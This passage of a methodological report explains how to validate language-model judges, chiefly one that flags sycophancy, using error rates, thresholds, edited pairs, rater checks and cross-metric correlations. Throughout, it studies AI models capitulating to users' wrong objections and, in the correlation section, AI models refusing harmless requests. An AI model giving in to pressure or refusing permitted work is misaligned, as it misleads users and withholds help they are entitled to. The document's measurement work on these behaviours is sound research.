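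In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses violate a policy. Judge A has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 85%, while Judge B has 57% and 92%. B has higher accuracy than A (90% versus 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (75% versus 81%). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each time checking which judge best ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1, which combines precision and sensitivity.

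The paper's argument leaves out noise. J determines how much of a true difference between models appears in the judge's labels, but false positives also make the reported rates vary more from sample to sample. When two models have similar rates, a judge's ability to tell them apart is roughly proportional to J/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of replies the judge flags. In another of the paper's examples, the base rate is 20%. One judge has a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 97.5%, and the other has 20% and 100%. The paper ranks the first judge higher because its balanced accuracy is slightly higher. But the ratio is 0.88 for the first judge and 1.02 for the second, so the second would need fewer replies to detect the same difference. Balanced accuracy is a good default for discarding judges that ignore one class, but it is less reliable for choosing between two decent judges of a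 rare behaviour.

Collot and colleagues also reject kappa, because it depends on the base rate and because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the right answers are known. The second objection is weaker for sycophancy, where the "right answers" are the raters' judgements. Kappa is useful there for comparing how well the judge agrees with the raters with how well the raters agree with one another, provided both are measured on the same replies.

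### What studies with separate error rates have found

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these studies in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 language models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of them. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

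Overall accuracy hid how often the judges accepted invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share among the 14 judges. The judges are from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

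Other judges are too strict. *SARSteer* (2025) compared a safety judge with annotators who labelled 500 responses without knowing the judge's verdict. The judge missed only 3 of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, apparently because of their topic. The paper gives the false negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%, but the denominator should be 186, which makes the rate 1.6%. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge of legal answers was stricter than the two authors who checked it, and rejected some answers that were correct but underspecified.

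Two of the studies concern sycophancy, and both are small. *PersistBench* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 50 responses. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, used 73 responses from Gemini models, and the raters considered only nine of them sycophantic. The raters were Keough, three family members and one other person, and he describes the result as a consistency check rather than independent evidence.

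The table treats the undesirable response as the target in every study, so some rates are the reverse of those in the papers.

| Study | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Invalid feedback | typically under 25% | mostly over 96% |
| *SARSteer* | Unsafe response | 98% (183 of 186) | 86% (271 of 314) |
| *Beyond Case Law* | Incorrect legal answer | 97% | 85% |
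| *PersistBench* | Sycophantic response | 81% (25 of 31) | 74% (14 of 19) |
| Keough | Sycophantic response | 67% (6 of 9) | 100% (64 of 64) |

Judges evidently don't all have the same bias, so an evaluator can't assume one in advance. Of the four judges with complete counts or percentages, Keough's has the highest accuracy, 95.9%, but it missed a third of the sycophantic responses.

### Moving the threshold

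Suppose the sycophancy judge scores replies from 0 to 10, and the counts above come from flagging every reply that scores 6 or more. Raising this cut-off tends to increase specificity and reduce sensitivity, and lowering it does the opposite.

| Flag at or above | Sycophantic replies flagged (of 50) | Other replies flagged (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are right | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
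|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 114 | 92% | 88% | 29% | 88.2% | 90% |
| 6 | 40 | 38 | 80% | 96% | 51% | 95.2% | 88% |
| 8 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 99% | 75% | 97.0% | 79% |

Accuracy is highest at a cut-off of 8 and balanced accuracy at 4, but the right choice depends on what happens to flagged replies. If a person will read each one before anyone acts on it, a cut-off of 4 may be best, since a missed reply is lost but a false alarm takes only a minute to read. If the flags go straight into a training set as examples of sycophancy, 29% is far too low. For comparing models with rates near 5%, the ratio given earlier is 2.2 at a cut-off of 4, 2.8 at 6 and 3.0 at 8, so the strictest cut-off needs the fewest replies.

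A panel of judges has a threshold too, which is the number of votes needed to reject a response. Under majority voting, the 14 judges in *Beyond Consensus* rejected 19.2% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then let any four judges veto a piece of feedback, which raised the figure to 30.9% while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. About a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could catch it.

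The evaluator should choose the cut-off using one set of labelled replies and measure the error rates on another. Otherwise the cut-off will partly fit chance features of the first set, and the error rates will look lower than they would be on new replies.

### Scores, rankings and pairwise choices

Evaluators who report the scores themselves often validate the judge by correlating its scores with human raters' scores. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether they agree. Suppose raters give four replies scores of 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the judge gives them 3, 5, 6 and 8. The correlation is 1.0, but each of the judge's scores is 2 points too high. A cut-off of 6 would flag two replies based on the judge's scores, but only one based on the raters'.

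Real judges show milder versions of this. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), human ratings of bias generally rose with the judge's but covered a narrower range. They were higher than the judge's at the bottom of the scale and slightly lower at the top.

The right statistic depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. If the value of the score matters, as in "the average reply scored 3.2" or "no reply may score above 5", the evaluator can report the average difference between judge and raters, which reveals a constant offset, and the average size of the error, ignoring its direction. The share of exact matches is also easy to understand. Weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to ordered scores by penalising large disagreements more than small ones. If the evaluator only wants to rank replies or models, a constant offset is harmless and a rank correlation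 such as Spearman's is appropriate.

Plain accuracy works well when the judge picks the better of two replies. Collot and colleagues point out that such comparisons produce balanced labels, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same answer. This holds as long as the evaluator varies which reply comes first, in which case guessing scores 50%.

Reporting more than one statistic is best, since different statistics can rank judges differently. *FIGS* (2026) tested two judges of sycophancy on a four-point scale. On held-out responses, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the higher weighted kappa (0.68 against 0.63 for GLM-5.3-Flash), but GLM gave the same score as the human more often (63% against 59%) and had the smaller average error (0.53 points against 0.61). Weighted kappa can also give too favorable an impression of a judge. The sycophancy judge in *PersistBench* had a weighted kappa of 0.73,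 but its score matched the human label on only 27 of 50 responses.

A judge can also agree with human raters on yes-or-no verdicts but not on scores. Keough found a kappa of 0.78 between his judge's verdicts and the raters', but a Spearman correlation of only 0.23 between their sycophancy scores. The verdict came from a separate scale for whether the model refused the request, so validating it provided little evidence that the sycophancy scale was accurate.

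However, even an accurate judge can have a low correlation with human raters if they give nearly every reply the same score, because there is then little ranking to reproduce. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) studied judges that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Judge and human scores correlated at 0.78 to 0.87 on pairs that didn't match, but at only 0.23 to 0.41 on pairs that did. Because the humans had scored all the matching pairs high, the paper doesn't treat the low correlations as proof of bias in the judges.

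### How many labels are enough

The 80% sensitivity estimate is less precise than the 96% specificity estimate because it rests on 50 replies rather than 950. The 95% confidence interval (calculated by Wilson's method, which works better than the textbook formula for small samples) runs from 67% to 89% for sensitivity and from 94.6% to 97.1% for specificity. Even with 1,000 replies in the sample, the judge could be missing anywhere from a tenth to a third of sycophantic ones. Keough's sensitivity, based on nine positives, has an interval from 35% to 88%.

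Advice about total sample size can therefore mislead. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites an earlier calculation that a study aiming for a kappa of 0.6 needs at least 113 labelled responses. At a base rate of 5%, 113 random replies would include about six sycophantic ones. (The paper itself labelled 300.)

An evaluator needs about 250 sycophantic replies to estimate a sensitivity near 80% to within 5 percentage points, and about 370 non-sycophantic ones to estimate a specificity near 96% to within 2 points. A random sample would have to contain around 5,000 replies to include 250 sycophantic ones. The evaluator can label far fewer by enriching the sample, for example by drawing more replies from conversations in which users push hard.

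Enrichment changes accuracy, precision and kappa because they depend on the mix of replies, as the column for a 50% base rate shows. An accuracy of 88% on a half-and-half sample would reflect that mix as much as the judge's performance. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one kind of reply, so they stay the same, but only if the added replies are typical of their kind. Blatant capitulations written to enrich the sample will inflate sensitivity, and extra look-alikes will lower specificity. The next section adds look-alikes deliberately to find out what causes the false positives.

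The usual calculation also gives the wrong rates if the evaluator selects replies by the judge's own label. Suppose that, to save labelling, the evaluator labels all 78 replies the judge flagged and a random 78 of the 922 it did not. The first group contains 40 sycophantic replies and the second about one, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 98% and its specificity 67%. Weighting each unflagged reply by 922/78 corrects this, but the estimate of sensitivity would then depend on the one or two missed replies that happened to be sampled.

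*SyPS* (2026), which measures how sycophancy varies with the wording of prompts, balanced its validation sample on the judge's labels where possible. It also left out the 7.2% of responses that annotators found unclear. The judge probably does worst on those, so agreement on the rest will tend to be higher than on everything the judge has to label.

The best mix of labels depends on their purpose. If the evaluator will use them to correct the judge's reported rate, a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues suggests labeling about five non-sycophantic replies for every sycophantic one in this example. This is because errors on the more common kind of reply distort the rate most. For choosing a judge, Collot and colleagues found in simulations that labels beyond the first 1,000 to 2,000 added little benefit.

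### Agreement with fallible raters

All these calculations treat the raters as correct. When the target is rare, even a few rating errors can noticeably lower a judge's measured sensitivity. Suppose raters identify all 50 sycophantic replies but also mislabel 10 of the other 950 as sycophantic. A perfect judge would then agree with them on 99% of replies, but it would seem to miss 10 of 60, for a sensitivity of 83%. An evaluator who sees a sensitivity of 80% should therefore read the missed replies to check whether the judge or the raters were wrong.

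*Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested a judge that marks answers to questions about medical images. The reference labels came from a program that compared each answer with the correct text, and the judge disagreed with them on 2,682 of 128,613 answers. One of the authors reviewed 150 of the disagreements and found the judge right in 91.3% of them. The program's errors were mostly due to its inability to handle synonyms and formatting.

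Reviewing only the replies on which the judge and raters disagree is biased, because it can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it. This review misses any errors they share on replies where they agree. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two language models to judge tutoring conversations. The authors settled the 530 cases on which the models disagreed and also checked a random 100 on which they agreed. In ten of those 100, both models had passed a response that the authors considered sycophantic.

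A judge's explanation can also sway the people reviewing its labels. In *DyMT-ESB* (2026), annotators re-examined cases where they had disagreed with a judge of social bias, this time seeing the judge's label and rationale. They often decided that the judge's label was acceptable. The rationale may have contained something they had missed, or it may simply have been persuasive, and the study can't distinguish the two. The paper sensibly reports this result as a supplement to the original agreement figures. A better check would show a new rater both labels without revealing which came from the judge.

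Agreement between raters roughly indicates how much agreement to expect from a judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), two people labeled each of 90 responses. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76), and the judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). The definition is hard enough to apply that the judge has little room to do better. If raters agreed with one another only 60% of the time, a similar rate of agreement with the judge would be very weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

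A judge can match the majority label more often than raters match each other without being better than a person, because a majority of three raters is more stable than any one rater and so easier to match. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, the judge matched the majority label 81.5% of the time, while pairs of raters matched 75.2% of the time. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) explains a similar result the same way: its judge's scores correlated with the average of three ratings more closely than individual raters' scores did with each other. A fair comparison would hold out one rater at a time and test both that rater and the judge against the others.

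## Testing whether the metric responds to anything else

The judge's specificity of 96% is an average over 950 replies, some much harder to label than others. In 100 of them, the user's objection was right and the model correctly changed its answer, for example from Sydney to Canberra. The other 850 are easy cases, such as a model repeating its answer of Canberra.

| Replies that are not sycophantic | Number | Flagged by the judge | Specificity |
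|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted changes of mind | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| Plain cases | 850 | 8 | 99% |
| All | 950 | 38 | 96% |

Only about a tenth of these replies are look-alikes, so the judge's 70% specificity on them barely lowers its overall specificity. If half were look-alikes, the same judge's overall specificity would fall to about 85%. The 70% is uncertain because it is based on 100 look-alikes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 78%.

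The share of look-alikes depends partly on the model under test. A model that is weak at geography gives more wrong answers, so users correct it more often and it makes more warranted changes of mind. Suppose two models each give in on 5% of occasions. The first has the mix of other replies shown above, while half of the second model's other replies are warranted changes of mind. The judge will report a rate of 7.8% for the first model and 18.7% for the second. An evaluator who knew only the overall specificity would conclude that the second model is far more sycophantic, when it just makes more mistakes.

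Published benchmarks can have the same weakness. *FIGS* criticises two earlier ones, SycEval and SYCON Bench, for not separating capitulation from justified changes of position. But SycEval does record changes towards the right answer separately from changes away from it, although it calls both sycophancy, as Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. *FIGS* has one rule for resisting pressure and another for updating on evidence, so a model can't do well on both by never changing its position.

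The breakdown shows where the judge fails but not why. A judge that responded only to a change of answer would flag warranted changes as often as sycophantic ones. This judge flags 30% of the warranted changes and 80% of the sycophantic ones, so something else must affect its label. If many of the 30 false positives contain apologies, the apologies may be the cause, but apologetic replies may also be longer or respond to angrier users, so it takes further tests to find out which of these affects the label.

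### Four tests from drug analysis

Drug developers face a similar problem when an assay reacts to impurities. The FDA's validation guideline describes several ways to check for interference, and four of them can be readily adapted to test a judge.

| Test of a drug assay | Counterpart for the judge | What would count against the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Measure samples that lack the analyte | Blank cases: the user objects and the model repeats Canberra, with no apology or hedging | It flags them |
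| Measure materials closely related to the analyte | Look-alikes: the user is right and the model changes its answer | It flags them |
| Add an impurity and measure again | Edited pairs: the same exchange with a different length, tone, format or stated confidence | Its label changes |
| Compare with a procedure that uses a different measurement principle | A second metric of another kind, such as a program that checks cities against an answer key | The two disagree mainly on cases that share some irrelevant feature |

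Blank cases are easy to produce but not very informative, because even a poor judge will usually get them right. They are still worth including, because if the judge flagged a tenth of them, its errors on look-alikes might have nothing to do with their resemblance to sycophancy.

Most of the labelling effort should go to look-alikes, especially the closest ones. For methods that separate a sample into components, FDA suggests examining the two components that are hardest to separate. The equivalent for the sycophancy judge is a pair of exchanges that differ only in which city is right. The evaluator should also collect the other look-alikes listed in the definition, such as clarified questions and role-play, and report specificity separately for each kind instead of adding these exchanges to the 950.

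A test set can easily omit some combinations of conditions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) counts how often models abandon correct answers when users push back without new information, and how often they correct wrong answers when users supply evidence. These conditions differ in both whether the original answer was correct and whether the user gave evidence. This is fine for the paper's purpose, but the two conditions would make a poor test set for a judge, because a judge that relied only on whether the user gave evidence would label both correctly. It would then wrongly flag a model that corrected its answer from Sydney to Canberra after an objection without evidence. A complete set has all four combinations of right or wrong original answer, with or without evidence. Under the definition adopted earlier, only abandoning a correct answer without evidence is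 sycophantic.

A second metric is useful when suitable look-alikes or edits are hard to make. For questions about capitals, a program could check whether the model's original answer matched the key and whether its final reply still names the right city. It would never flag a warranted change of mind, because that starts from a wrong answer. It would therefore disagree with the judge on all 30 of those false positives, without anyone having to label them first. A crude version would miss a reply such as "Canberra was my mistake, it's Sydney", which still contains the right city. But a program is unlikely to share the mistakes of a language model judge, whereas a second language model with a similar prompt may well share them.

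The FDA also allows developers to skip these experiments if the physics of the method guarantees its specificity. A program that compares a multiple-choice letter with the answer key comes close to that standard, but a language model used as a judge does not.

### Changing one feature at a time

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) gives a formal version of the test with edited pairs. Let *s*(*x*) be the judge's score for a text *x*, and let *T* be an edit that keeps the text's facts and logic but changes its surface, for instance its tone. An unbiased judge gives the same score on average before and after the edit:

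average of *s*(*T*(*x*)) = average of *s*(*x*).

It is hard to find an edit that changes only one thing. SycEval compares objections raised before the model answers with objections raised afterwards, and attributes the difference in sycophancy to timing. But Gupta and colleagues point out that in the two milder versions of the objection, only the early one names the answer that the user prefers. They therefore wrote a late objection that also names an answer.

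In five tests on three small models, naming an answer raised the rate at which models ended up with the user's answer by 14 to 49 percentage points. With naming held constant, models in three of the tests followed the user less when the objection came first, which is the opposite of the effect SycEval reports. In the other two tests, both with Qwen3-4B, the effect did not reverse. The flaw is in the benchmark's prompts, not its judge, but an evaluator who edits replies can easily make the same mistake of changing two things at once. For example, adding an apology to a reply also makes it longer. A second edit that adds a neutral sentence of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to length.

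*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses edits to test metrics that its system assembles from fewer than 100 pieces of human feedback. A language model devised ways to make outputs worse, and a fixed set of rewrites, such as rephrasing and synonyms, changed other outputs while preserving their quality. The paper defines "sensitivity" differently from this report, as the share of damaged outputs that score lower than the originals. Its "stability" is one minus the average size of the change in score after a harmless rewrite. The metrics scored damaged outputs lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for a random baseline, and they also beat that baseline on stability.

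Testing both harmful and harmless edits is a good idea, but sensitivity and stability are in different units and can be misleading together. Suppose a metric runs from 0 to 1 and every edit, harmful or harmless, lowers its score by 0.01. Its sensitivity is 100% and its stability is 99%, yet you can't use its scores to tell damage from rephrasing. Deliberate damage may also be easier to detect than ordinary differences in quality. On a travel-planning dataset used in the test, the rank correlation between the metrics and human ratings was 0.37 with one underlying model and −0.03 with another.

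### A response table for the judge

Measuring every effect in the same units avoids this problem. Chemistry has a precedent in the matrix that shows how each sensor responds to each component of a sample, although Vessman and colleagues call the procedure very demanding. A judge has only one output, so a table with one row per feature is enough.

To build the test set, the evaluator takes 100 sycophantic exchanges and makes a twin of each by swapping the two answers, so that the user is right and the assistant's change of answer is warranted. The difference in flag rates between the originals and the twins measures how strongly the judge responds to sycophancy. For every other feature being tested, the evaluator then writes two versions of each of the 200 exchanges, such as one with an apology and one without. In this invented example, the judge flags 80% of the unedited sycophantic exchanges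 and 30% of their unedited twins, the same rates as before.

| What differs | Flags among 100 sycophantic exchanges | Flags among 100 twins | Average shift | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target:** whether the user is right | 80 | 30 | 50 points | 54% |
| No apology → apology | 64 → 84 | 12 → 36 | +22 points | 24% |
| Hesitant user → certain user | 76 → 84 | 24 → 36 | +10 points | 12% |
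| Original length → twice as long | 80 → 82 | 30 → 32 | +2 points | 5% |
| Plain text → bulleted list | 80 → 79 | 30 → 31 | 0 points | 11% |
| Nothing (the judge runs again) | 80 → 80 | 30 → 30 | 0 points | 3% |

The target row should have the largest shift by a wide margin. Here that shift is 50 points, so the judge responds to whether the user was right. But adding an apology raises the share of flagged exchanges by 22 points, nearly half as much. Apologies make the judge catch more sycophancy but also flag more warranted changes, which raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity.

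The last column shows effects that cancel out in the average. Turning replies into bulleted lists leaves the total number of flags unchanged but changes 11% of the labels, while rerunning the judge on the same text changes 3%. Format therefore affects the judge, but not in a consistent direction. The effects might not cancel for a model whose lists look different.

In a short summary, the evaluator can report the target's shift and the strongest interference as a fraction of that shift (50 points and 0.44, for apologies). Averaging the fractions across all rows would be a mistake, because the evaluator could improve the average by adding features that nobody expected to matter.

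A weaker interference can do more harm than a stronger one. If every model faces the same scripted users, the users' certainty will affect all the reported rates, though not necessarily by the same amount. Apologies threaten comparisons more because models differ in how often they apologise. Suppose two models have the same mix of replies as the original sample, including a true sycophancy rate of 5%, but one always apologises when it changes its answer and the other never does. The judge will report 8.6% for the apologetic model and 5.2% for the other.

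A small shift doesn't prove that a feature is harmless. The 2-point shift for length has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to +5 points, so these exchanges can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. Before reporting no effect, Gupta and colleagues sensibly require either a test showing that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, or a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data support no effect over some effect. If the sycophancy judge produces a score as well as a flag, the evaluator should also tabulate changes in the score. An apology that raises a score from 2 to 4 doesn't change the flag at a cut-off of 6 but would at a cut-off of 4.

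### Length and format effects in published tests

Soumik (2026) asked five language models to choose the better of two replies that should have tied in *Judging the Judges*. Some pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds formatting such as headings and lists. In other pairs, one reply was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. A score of +1 means the judge always preferred the formatted or longer reply, and −1 means it always preferred the other.

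| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown may make a reply easier to read, so preferring it may be reasonable. Soumik checked this by asking two people to choose between the replies in 30 of the pairs. The two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but it suggests that most of the judges' preference is excessive. The order of the replies, which worried earlier researchers, had almost no effect.

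The results for length are less clear. There were 50 pairs, so Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs. Soumik also tested whether judges prefer a complete reply to one cut off partway, and all five did at least 88% of the time. But the complete reply was always longer, so a judge that always chose the longer one would have passed, and the result doesn't support his view that the judges' choices depend on more than length. A better control would make the longer reply worse, for example by adding a false statement.

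All five judges date from 2025 or earlier and chose between replies rather than flagging sycophancy, so the size of these effects won't carry over to the sycophancy judge. But the variation among the five is a good reason to make a new response table for each judge. Ryan and colleagues likewise found that metrics developed with one language model performed worse with another.

An older approach tries to remove length effects statistically. AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses a language model to compare replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily verbosity could change the results. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, scores 50% against itself by definition. Asking it to be concise lowered its score to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised its score to 64.3%.

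The correction predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the reply, how its length differs from the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. It then sets the length difference to zero and recalculates each model's win rate. This narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rate to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the voters may also prefer long replies.

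The correction works only if each model's replies vary enough in length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model always writes long replies, the data can't show how it would do with short ones. AlpacaEval doesn't check whether the lengths vary enough. The paper suggests prompting such models to write both shorter and longer replies, which makes the correction more like a test with edited pairs, although asking a model to be brief may also change what it says.

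### Does a judge favour its own replies?

Some judges appear to prefer text they wrote, an effect called self-preference. This would matter for the sycophancy judge if the model under test came from the same developer. Self-preference is harder to test for than the effect of length because an evaluator can't change who wrote a reply while keeping the reply the same. A judge may also rate its own replies highly simply because they are good.

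*Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for quality by subtracting a "gold" judgement of each reply from the judge's score for it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares how different judges rank the same answer. It subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote the answer from the average rank given by outside judges, so a positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. This cancels out the answer's quality but not the judge's preferences, because a model that favours short answers will tend to write them and rank them highly, whoever the author is.

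Difficult questions can also make a judge look biased towards its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability that a judge would choose its own answer over a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from a different model. If the judge still picks the inferior answer about as often, the likely cause is that it can't tell which is better. On one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B had an average probability of 39.1% of choosing its own inferior answer, but only 6.8 points remained after subtracting the figure for other models' answers. For Gemma 2 9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained, so some self-preference seems to be real.

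About half of the earlier results that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined were no longer statistically significant. The body of the paper attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, but the abstract uses the same percentage for the share covered by results that stayed significant. The results for individual models are therefore safer to rely on.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found raw differences misleading. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and its scores for other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Across all ten judges, the study found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality.

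A judge might still favour models from its own family for reasons other than recognising them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore records how predictable each reply's wording is to the judge, to see how far familiar wording explains any family preference. For the sycophancy judge, the simplest check is to have judges from several developers label the same replies. If one judge is lenient only towards its own family, the evaluator can compare its labels on that family's replies with the raters' labels.

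### Control tasks for probes

Metrics that learn from labelled data need another kind of test, because they can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang developed one for probes that identify parts of speech from a model's internal states. They suspected that some of these probes had only learned which label usually goes with which word. Their control task assigns each distinct word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well on it only by memorising the labels.

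A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, defined here as the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Accuracy on the real task alone would have slightly favoured the network, even though it was much better at memorising. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

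Other researchers questioned the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random label in the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, and reports that this doesn't require the same tuning of the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.5% on a control task, which made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

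High selectivity also rules out only the shortcut built into the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in treating it as a sign that the model's internal states encode the target property. A probe that hasn't memorised words could still rely on their position in a sentence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) improves on this by designing its controls around a specific shortcut. Its probes examine states from different points in a model's written reasoning, and the outcome they predict is more common at earlier points. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same point, where position can't distinguish one state from another. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control.

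An evaluator can apply the same idea to a judge that was never trained on the labels by comparing cases that share the suspect feature. In the response table, the judge flags 84% of sycophantic exchanges with apologies and 36% of their non-sycophantic twins, a gap of 48 points. Without apologies, it flags 64% and 12%, a gap of 52 points. The judge separates the two kinds about equally well either way, so an apology acts much like a lower cut-off for flagging. That is a milder fault than responding to apologies alone, and rewording the judge's instructions might fix it.

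### Accidental changes and untested features

An edit can change the target without the evaluator noticing. *BASIL* (2025) warns that prompts meant to induce sycophancy may give the model valid evidence, so that changing its answer is reasonable. *Inside the Unfair Judge* inserts a plausible academic citation as one of its edits and treats it as a surface feature. In the sycophancy example, adding a citation to the user's objection would supply evidence, so the exchange would no longer meet the definition and the judge would be right to change its label. An apology also needs careful wording, because "Sorry, I was wrong" is a concession as well as an apology, while "Sorry for the confusion" is only an apology.

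The best safeguard is to have raters label both versions of each exchange without knowing which one the evaluator edited. If the reference label changes, the evaluator can't use the pair to test interference. The evaluator should report how many pairs they excluded for this reason, because an edit that often changes the label probably needs rewriting.

A response table also covers only the features that someone thought to include. FDA's approach has the same limitation, since it leaves the choice of potentially interfering materials to scientific judgement. Evaluators can find new rows by reading the judge's errors and its disagreements with the second metric, and by asking people who haven't worked on the judge. Testing features one at a time will still miss errors that only occur when certain features are combined. For example, a model's apology and a user's claim to be a geographer might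 each have no effect on the judge's output, but the judge might flag almost any exchange that contains both. Testing every combination of ten yes-or-no features would take 1,024 versions of each exchange, so the evaluator has to choose the combinations most likely to occur in the models under test.

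## Comparing the metric with other metrics across many models

The response table shows that the judge reacts to apologies, but only because someone thought to test them. Comparing the judge with other metrics doesn't require guessing what else it might react to. If the judge measures sycophancy, it should rank models in much the same order as other sycophancy metrics do, and in a different order from metrics of something else. Psychologists use "convergent validity" for agreement with other measures of the same target, and "discriminant validity" for weaker agreement with measures of different targets.

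A metric should correlate with other metrics of the same skill, and less strongly with metrics of different skills. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. But if MATH scores correlate just as strongly with scores on history trivia, the two benchmarks may only be measuring how well a model does on benchmarks in general. Bean and colleagues say that a test should ideally correlate "with, and only with" tests for similar phenomena. Taken literally, that is too strict for language models, because a model that is good at one task tends to be good at most others.

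### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check both properties at once. Researchers measure several targets with each of several methods, then tabulate the correlations between all the results.

The invented matrix below covers two targets, sycophancy and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Two methods measure each target. A language-model judge scores free-form replies, and a program records which option a model picks in a multiple-choice version of the same situations. Each of 40 models therefore gets four scores, and a higher score means more of the unwanted behaviour. The figures in brackets are correlations between a metric's scores on two different sets of questions.

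| | Sycophancy, judge | Over-refusal, judge | Sycophancy, program | Over-refusal, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sycophancy, judge** | (0.90) | | | |
| **Over-refusal, judge** | 0.45 | (0.88) | | |
| **Sycophancy, program** | **0.60** | 0.15 | (0.92) | |
| **Over-refusal, program** | 0.10 | **0.55** | 0.35 | (0.90) |

| Cells | Values here | What they should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Same target, same method (in brackets) | 0.88 to 0.92 | The highest in the matrix, since each metric should agree with itself |
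| Same target, different methods (in bold) | 0.60 and 0.55 | High, and above all the correlations between different targets |
| Different targets, same method | 0.45 and 0.35 | Low, and close to the row below |
| Different targets, different methods | 0.15 and 0.10 | The lowest in the matrix |

The correlations in this matrix are in the right order, but using the same method for both behaviours raises the average correlation between sycophancy and over-refusal from about 0.13 to 0.40. Apologies could explain part of this increase. Refusals often begin with "I'm sorry", so if the same language model labels both behaviours and tends to flag apologies, models that apologise a lot will get high scores for both. If the same-method correlations were higher than the same-target ones, the scores would depend more on how the evaluator measured than on what they were trying to measure.

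The sample size is the number of models, 40, even if each score is based on thousands of replies. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.35 to 0.77 for the correlation of 0.60, and 0.16 to 0.67 for the correlation of 0.45. The evaluator therefore can't be confident that the judge's sycophancy scores agree better with the program's sycophancy scores than with the judge's own over-refusal scores. Including several versions of the same model adds less information than including unrelated models. Noisy scores also weaken all the correlations.

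### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

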